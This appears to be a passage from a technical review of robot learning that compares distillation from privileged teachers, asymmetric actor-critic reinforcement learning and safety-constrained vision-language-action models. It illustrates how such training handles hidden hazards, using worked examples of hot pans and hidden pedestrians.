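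Li, Ling and colleagues (*FELT*, 2026) go further and remove the touch sensors from the robot. They trained a network on 2.6 million pairs of camera images and touch readings to predict what the fingertips would feel, and gave its internal features to policies that had only a camera and joint readings. Average success over four real tasks, with 40 trials each, rose from 45 to 64 percent, about the same as with real touch sensors.

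A further test by Li and colleagues gave a result similar to the one with the wax. They estimated the hand's next movement and the strength of its present contact, using either the predicted features or real touch readings. With the predicted features, errors were 7 to 16 percent smaller for the next movement but 31 to 82 percent larger for contact strength. Li and colleagues state that a camera cannot recover contact properties that leave no visual trace.

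In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a student that has no touch sensor to match the actions and internal features of a teacher that has one, without having it predict touch. On four simulated tasks, the student succeeded 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for a policy trained without touch and 79.5 percent for the teacher. Without feature matching, the student reached only 65 percent. A student that copied a camera-only teacher also improved, to 66 percent, so some of the gain did not come from touch.

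They then tried more tasks, and on three of them the teacher's advantage hardly transferred. Set beside the other results, these cases show how uneven the approach is:

| Task and measure | Camera only | Extra sensor in training only | Extra sensor on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax lifted in time (Kim and colleagues) | 15% | 100%, often early | 100% |
| Four real tasks, average success (Li and colleagues) | 45% | 64% | 63% |
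| Four simulated tasks, average success (Yang and colleagues) | 61.5% | 77.5% | 79.5% |
| Pulling out a key (Yang and colleagues) | 36% | 42% | 62% |
| Classifying by grasp (Yang and colleagues) | 48% | 51% | 99% |
| Inserting into a hole (Yang and colleagues) | 25% | 25% | 85% |

In the last two rows, as with the rice bottle, using the sensor solves most of the task, but a camera policy gains almost nothing from having trained with it. Yang and colleagues caution that their results do not establish why. The images may lack the information, or the training may have failed to extract it. Measuring how much of the teacher's advantage the images could support, as Kim and colleagues did for heat, would help distinguish these explanations. If a good classifier cannot predict from the camera images whether the part has jammed, longer training will not help, and the robot needs the touch sensor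 or an insertion method that is safe when parts jam.

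## Rewarding the camera policy directly, with hazard information kept in training

A robot that cannot tell whether a part has jammed or a pan is hot needs a way of working that is acceptable either way. The teacher's labels do not contain one, because the teacher always knows and acts accordingly. Reinforcement learning can find one by having the student act in the simulator on its own observations and penalizing every burn, including burns that no camera image could have predicted. The temperature is used only during training, to set the penalty and often also as an input to a second network, the critic, which researchers discard afterward.

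### How a privileged critic works

A policy that learns from reward has to find out which of its actions made an episode go well or badly. A critic helps by predicting how much reward the rest of the episode will bring, so that the policy can learn from the difference between the prediction and the result. The robot does not need the critic once training is over, so the critic can receive the full state while the policy receives only images. Roboticists call this arrangement asymmetric actor-critic. A training step goes like this:

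1. The policy chooses an action *a* from its observation history *h*.
2. The simulator computes the reward *r*, including any penalty for harm, and the next state *s′*.
3. The critic predicts the total future reward from the true state before and after the action, *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s′*).
4. The program computes the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted:

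$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

5. The optimiser makes the action more likely after *h* if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also corrects the critic's prediction.

In the kitchen where 5 percent of identical-looking pans are hot, suppose that the student currently grasps half of them with a bare gripper and uses the mitt for the rest. The critic receives the temperature, so it predicts a loss of 50.5 points for a hot pan and 0.5 for a cold one. Using the mitt therefore has an advantage of +49.5 on a hot pan and −0.5 on a cold one. The student cannot tell the pans apart, so both numbers adjust the same probability, and their average decides the direction:

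$$0.05 \times 49.5 - 0.95 \times 0.5 = 2.0 .$$

Training makes the student more likely to use the mitt. If the student grasps a share *q* of the pans with a bare gripper, the mitt's average advantage is 4*q*, which stays positive until the student uses the mitt every time. The student's expected cost is then 1.00, compared with 4.80 for the student that copies the teacher.

A critic that received only the image would lead to the same policy, but more slowly. It would predict a loss of 3 points for every pan, so each burn would be 97 points worse than predicted. The average squared advantage, a measure of how noisy the training signal is, would be about 241, compared with 123 for the critic that receives the temperature.

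### Why the critic also needs the student's history

A privileged critic can undervalue checks that the robot should make before acting. Touching a pan with the thermometer gives the student a new observation but doesn't change the pan or the arm. If the critic receives only the state, *V*(*s′*) equals *V*(*s*), and the advantage of the test is −0.2 on every pan, which is the penalty for the delay. Training then makes the robot test less often, even though testing every pan is the best policy available.

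A critic that receives both the history and the state, *V*(*h*, *s*), can assign different values before and after the test. For a student that uses the mitt when it has no reading and acts on the reading when it has one, testing a cold pan has an advantage of +0.8 because the student can then skip the mitt. Testing a hot pan has an advantage of −0.2 because the student still uses the mitt. The average advantage is +0.75, which is the difference between always using the mitt (1.00) and testing (0.25).

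Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, identified this flaw in the standard method and proposed the critic with both inputs, which removes the bias. Their experiments confirmed the problem in tasks where the observations leave out a lot, though with only one training algorithm. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same flaw for teams of agents that must work out where their teammates are. Adding the history removes the bias but in theory makes the training signal noisier. The choice of critic made little difference in most of the tests, but the critic with both inputs usually did better on more complicated tasks and on those where agents observed less.

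The bias enters at step 4, where the program uses the critic's prediction in place of the reward from the rest of the episode. If the program instead waits for the episode to end and uses the reward the student actually earned, the total includes the benefit of the test but is noisier. Many algorithms blend the two calculations, so they keep part of the bias. The bias doesn't affect the mitt, because its consequences arrive at once and don't have to be predicted.

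### Budgets and rare hazards

Reward produces precaution only if the expected harm outweighs the delay. In a constrained decision process, which caps the average cost, a high cap can remove the incentive for precaution. Burns would count towards the cost, and the delay from using the mitt would reduce the task reward. Grasping every pan with a bare gripper has an expected cost of 5, so with a cap of 5 or more the student never uses the mitt. With a cap of 1, the best policy grasps one pan in five, chosen at random, with a bare gripper, which brings the expected cost to exactly 1. The student uses the mitt every time only if the cap is zero.

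The hazard can also be too rare in training. As before, the mitt is worth using only if more than 1 percent of pans are hot. If the simulator heats 0.5 percent of pans, a bare grasp loses half a point on average, and a student trained on reward will correctly learn never to use the mitt. In a real kitchen where 5 percent of pans are hot, it will burn itself on every hot pan.

Unlike a distilled student, a student trained on reward behaves the same at any share of hot pans above 1 percent, whether 3 percent or 60 percent. The threshold for the parked vans is lower, at one hidden pedestrian per 500 vans, because a collision loses 1,000 points and slowing down loses 2.

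### Copying compared with reward on walking robots

Distillation is still attractive because it takes less compute. Song and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning that used no privileged information, even in the critic, and found that their relative performance depended on how randomly the hidden state changed.

Their theoretical model, the perturbed Block MDP, is a task with a hidden state and noisy observations. At each step, the observation identifies the state with probability at least 1 − δ. Otherwise it can be anything, including the normal view of a different state. For example, a warehouse robot might recognise which shelf it is at 99 times out of 100 and mistake it for another once.

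If the hidden state changes without randomness, a misleading image does little harm, because earlier images and the robot's own actions narrow down that state. Song and colleagues prove that in this case the distilled student falls short of its teacher by an amount proportional to δ, plus a term that shrinks as the student sees more recent images. With δ = 0.01, each additional image reduces their bound on that term by a factor of about 3.5.

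Randomness removes this protection. In the extreme case, the hidden state jumps to a random value at every step, so earlier images give no information about the current state. The student misreads the state about δ of the time however long its memory is, or about once in a 100-step episode when δ is 0.01. If the teacher takes a different action in every state, no student can reproduce its behaviour. This case is easy for reward training, because each step is a separate problem and the policy only has to find the best action for the current image.

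The experiments used three simulated walking tasks, with a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The students received the three most recent images. Without added randomness, DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and trained faster than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning kept up only on the walker. Song and colleagues then added random noise to every motor command, and the advantage of reinforcement learning over DAgger generally grew with the noise. Giving the student more images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but not distillation.

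They also found that the best teacher for a noisy robot can be one that trained with even more noise. They trained teachers at five noise levels, from 0.1 to 0.5, and distilled each into a student for a robot with noise of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. A possible reason is that a teacher trained with large motor errors acts similarly in similar states, so a student that slightly misjudges the state still picks nearly the right action. The benefit disappeared when the student's task had no noise.

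This would help a student that misjudges its distance from a pan by a centimetre but, like other training noise, it would not make an informed teacher treat hot and cold pans alike. The theoretical model also assumes that most observations identify the state, which is not true of a hot pan and a cold pan that look identical. Song and colleagues did not study tasks that require the robot to gather information. Their results are more relevant to cases like a person who walked behind a shelf with a second exit and may have left.

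### A guide that stays close to its student

Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, let a policy with privileged information explore, but repeatedly restrict it to behavior the student can copy. They use two small examples to show why this restriction is needed.

The first is the tiger problem again, with 1 point for opening the right door, 0 for opening the wrong one and a penalty of 0.1 for listening. Copying the informed teacher earns 0.5 on average, while listening first earns 0.9.

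In the second example, listening is not an option. The left door is worth 2 points when it is correct, and the right door is worth 1. The teacher always picks the correct door, but the student can't tell which one that is, so imitating the teacher leads it to choose at random and average 0.75 points. Always opening the left door would average 1. The student does worse only because the teacher's actions don't show the size of the rewards.

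Their method trains two policies together. The guider has the privileged information and the learner has only the student's observations. Each round has four steps:

1. The guider acts in the simulator.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the guider.
3. The learner trains to imitate the improved guider.
4. The program resets the guider to behave like the learner.

With the two unequal doors, both policies might start by choosing at random. In step 2, the guider shifts strongly towards the left door when left is correct, because that earns 2 points, and less strongly towards the right door when right is correct. The learner copies the average, which now favours the left door. The reset gives the guider the same preference, and over many rounds the learner settles on the left door. Li and colleagues prove that with exact updates, the learner improves as it would under ordinary reinforcement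 learning, even though it only imitates.

In practice, Li and colleagues replace the reset with a penalty for moving too far from the learner, and this approximation could matter for rare hazards. Suppose the guider can raise an action's probability by at most a fifth of its current value each round, and always raises it by that much. Starting from 50 percent, it would use the mitt on 60 percent of the hot pans and 40 percent of the cold ones. The learner would copy the average, 41 percent, and so use the mitt less often, because the limit makes the guider adjust equally for hot and cold pans even though a burn is 100 times worse than the delay. Smaller updates avoid this. The two main versions of the method also train the learner directly on reward, which would push it back towards the mitt, but Li and colleagues did not test rare hazards.

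Li and colleagues compared the method with others on simulated robots whose observations lacked joint velocities and contained noise. The two main versions generally did best, followed by reinforcement learning with a privileged critic. Methods that copied a teacher trained beforehand did well on only two of the robots and got worse quickly as the noise increased. ADVISOR, which shifts weight from imitation to reward, became plain reinforcement learning because the teacher was too hard to copy. On 15 memory games, the new method usually came first, and the privileged critic helped less than it had on the robots. The method can do worse than ordinary reinforcement learning if the guider is allowed to get too far ahead of the learner. This happened on a hard recall task where the learner's memory could not hold the information the guider had.

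### Direct training and distillation on a real arm

Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, compared direct reinforcement learning with distillation on a real robot arm. Each method received the equivalent of 150 hours of computing on an NVIDIA L40S graphics processor. The policy received joint readings and images from a wrist camera, while the critic received the simulator's state, including the objects' positions and velocities.

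Learning from images takes a lot of computation, mainly because training has to adjust a large vision network. Marangola and colleagues instead used DINOv3, a network pretrained on natural images, without changing it. They trained a small network on top to select which parts of DINOv3's output to use. This let them process each image once and reuse the result, and DINOv3 also worked with simple, fast rendering. They trained the distilled student with DAgger, using the same vision network.

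| Task | Direct training, simulation | Distillation, simulation | Direct training, real arm | Distillation, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 99.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Inserting a peg | 82.3% | 78.5% | 66.7% | 23.3% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 99.3% | 93.6% | 76.7% | 30.0% |

The two methods performed similarly in the unaltered simulation, so the information gap was probably small on these tasks. When Marangola and colleagues altered the simulation with heavier objects, shifted cameras or pushes, distillation lost about 42 percent of its success rate and direct training about 14 percent. On the real arm, both policies could lift the cube they had trained on, but with four unfamiliar objects the directly trained policy succeeded 88.8 percent of the time and the distilled one 50.0 percent.

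The real peg and block results come from 30 trials per method, and Marangola and colleagues report the best of three training runs for each. Performance on the real arm also depends heavily on the vision network. With direct training, two alternatives to the chosen network reached about 73 percent success on the simulated peg task but only 3.3 and 10 percent on the real arm.

The study measured task success and speed, and none of its tasks contained a hidden hazard or a penalty for harm. It is evidence that training directly from images is now practical and can transfer well, but it does not show that the resulting policies are more careful. The critic received only the state, so the method has the bias against checking described earlier.

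### Safety costs for models that follow instructions

Many recent robots run a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and a written instruction into motor commands. SafeVLA, published by Borong Zhang and colleagues in 2025, fine-tunes such a model under a limit on its expected cumulative safety cost, using a Lagrange multiplier. Its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, places a mobile robot with two cameras in simulated AI2-THOR homes to reach places or fetch objects without incurring safety costs. Since the cost is used only in training, a simulator could compute it from events that neither camera records, such as the robot's base hitting a chair behind it.

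Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, used SafeVLA as their main comparison. They object that a limit on average cost allows occasional violations, and that a penalty applied everywhere can make a policy timid in safe places. Their method instead trains a safety critic, which, like the value in the wax filter, estimates the worst safety margin still to come. On training examples where the critic rates the policy's action as safe, the policy trains on task reward alone. On the others, it trains only to raise the critic's rating.

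Tayal and Nambi compute the safety margin that the critic needs for every image without using the simulator's state. A vision-language model scores each image on a short list of questions. For the navigation robots, these cover how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it or touching it, how much of it is hidden, and how much room there is to manoeuvre. A simple statistical fit then converts the weighted total of the scores into a margin, using one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened. The deployed robot needs neither the scoring model nor the critic.

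They tested the method in five simulated environments. Success here means reaching the goal without a single violation, and cost is the average total per episode:

| Environment | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car, view from above | 8%, cost 45.7 | 22%, cost 2.66 | 32%, cost 1.30 |
| Small wheeled robot indoors | 30%, cost 22.2 | 34%, cost 14.6 | 54%, cost 6.90 |
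| Safety-CHORES, reaching a place | 45%, cost 13.2 | 59%, cost 1.82 | 68%, cost 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching an object | 15%, cost 14.1 | 34%, cost 8.98 | 49%, cost 5.50 |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 10%, cost 45.0 | 34%, cost 13.4 | 45%, cost 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57 percent compared with SafeVLA, but the five reductions in the table average about 47 percent. The improvement is large either way, and it persisted when colours and lighting were changed. A test on the wheeled robot suggests that the switching rule accounts for part of it. Success was 54 percent with the rule and 33 percent when the same critic was used as an ordinary penalty.

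When the researchers replaced the image scores with a plain collision signal, cost fell further for the wheeled robot (from 6.90 to 2.80) and the arm (from 3.50 to 1.20), but success also dropped, to 31 and 25 percent respectively. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the policy became too cautious because the signal changes only at the moment of collision and gives no warning beforehand.

Scoring images works poorly for hidden hazards. A hot, dry pan looks the same as a cold one, so it gets the same score, and the single label per episode cannot correct this because the fit uses only that score. The questions about hidden obstacles could still teach precaution. Images can show a blind spot without showing the person in it, so the robot can lose points for entering one too fast whether or not anybody is there.

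Supplying the margins from the simulator would bring back the temperature, but the critic could still approve the bare grasp. Suppose that a safe outcome has a margin of +1 and a burn has −5, the values in the collision test. The critic averages over pans that look alike, and

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-5) = 0.70$$

is positive, so the policy would train on speed alone and keep grasping with a bare gripper. The burn's margin would have to be below −19 to change that. A method that looks for the worst moment in an episode therefore still depends on an average when the hazard is hidden.

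A policy trained this way also has no separate safeguard when it runs. *VLSA* (2025) criticizes SafeVLA for this, arguing that reward training leaves safety dependent on the model's output, and instead adds a barrier filter to the robot. But such a filter needs the obstacles' positions.

### Mixing reward with a privileged teacher

*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) kept a small amount of imitation in the objective. The system leaves the large model unchanged and puts a small policy between it and the arm. The large model proposes a short path, and the small policy follows it while steering around obstacles or waiting for them to pass. The small policy receives the proposed path, the joint readings, and the position and size of a box around each obstacle.

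The teacher also receives the position of the object to pick up, which helps it get back to its task after a detour. The student trains to minimise

$$L_{\text{RL}} + 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{student}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}),$$

where the first part rewards completing the task and following the path, and subtracts points for collisions.

Across six simulated settings with still or moving obstacles, the system finished 52.8 percent of trials without a collision, compared with 23.7 percent for the best competing safety method, a version of the VLSA filter. On a real arm, with 15 trials for each combination of task and obstacle type, collision rates fell from 73–100 percent to 20–40 percent.

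Zou and colleagues also trained a student without a teacher, on the same reward, to put household objects into a container:

| | Success, no obstacles | Success, still obstacles | Success, moving obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 29% | 5% | 9% | 44% |
| Reward and teacher | 71% | 58% | 60% | 12% |

The privileged information here is about the goal, and the student receives obstacle information directly. On the real robot, an additional camera located the obstacles from printed markers. The result is therefore evidence that a teacher helps with exploration, but it does not show what the mixture does when the teacher has hazard information that the student lacks.

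The kitchen gives an idea of what would happen. Suppose that the student loses points for burns and delays, plus a weight λ times the imitation loss, and that the teacher takes the wrong action 1 percent of the time. The best student then uses the mitt with odds of *e*^(4/λ) to 62.5:

| Weight on imitation, λ | Pans grasped with the mitt |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically 100% |
| 0.5 | 98% |
| 1 | 47% |
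| 2 | 11% |

At the weight Zou and colleagues used, imitation would not undo the precaution, provided the reward is on the same scale as the points in this example. But this form of imitation loss can discourage checking, because it is large for any action the teacher almost never takes. With λ = 0.1, the student would test pans with the thermometer only if the teacher gave that action a probability above about seven in a million. If the teacher had completely abandoned the test during its own training, the student would learn to use the mitt instead.

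### Computing, exploration and hazard frequencies

Direct training is faster than it used to be, but it can still be slower than distillation. In Song and colleagues' noiseless tasks, distillation reached good performance sooner, even counting the time spent training the teacher. Marangola and colleagues matched distillation only with fast rendering and a pretrained vision network that they did not adjust. Detailed lighting, or training the vision network too, would have taken up most of their computing time. Detailed lighting may matter for hazards such as steam or a faint reflection, which simple graphics can leave out.

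Exploration is a bigger obstacle. The student in the kitchen learns to use the mitt only if it sometimes tries it. A check that needs several correct steps in a row, like the code in the Poisoned Doors task, is harder to find by chance. *SafeDojo* (2026) criticises constrained reinforcement learning without a world model for needing too much experience and exploring unsafely, and instead estimates future safety costs from predicted video. Unsafe exploration becomes a serious problem if training continues on the real robot.

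Rare hazards make both difficulties worse. In Marangola and colleagues' study, each policy update used 32 steps from each of 1,024 simulated robots, or 32,768 steps in total. Lifting a cube took the real arm about two seconds, or about 40 steps, so an update would cover roughly 800 grasps. If 5 percent of the objects were hot, about 40 of those grasps would involve a hot object. If one in 10,000 were hot, a hot object would appear about once every 12 updates, and the policy could stop using the mitt long before it had learned anything from burns. Tayal and Nambi store past experience so that their safety critic can learn repeatedly from rare unsafe moments, but they still list very rare events as a limitation.

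Researchers can make the hazard more common in training and correct for this by weighting the points. If half the simulated pans are hot but only 5 percent of real ones are, the program can multiply the points from each hot-pan episode by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and the points from each cold-pan episode by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The student then encounters plenty of hot pans and still learns the policy that suits the real kitchen.

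The correction requires the hazard's real frequency, which a simulator cannot supply. For pans, a researcher could estimate it by measuring the temperature of a few hundred pans in ordinary kitchens. A rough estimate would be enough, since the mitt is the right choice whenever more than 1 percent of pans are hot. Pedestrians step out from behind parked vans much more rarely, and how often they do varies with the street and the hour. The car would drive past at full speed if the estimate were one in 1,000 vans, but would slow down every time if it were one in 300.
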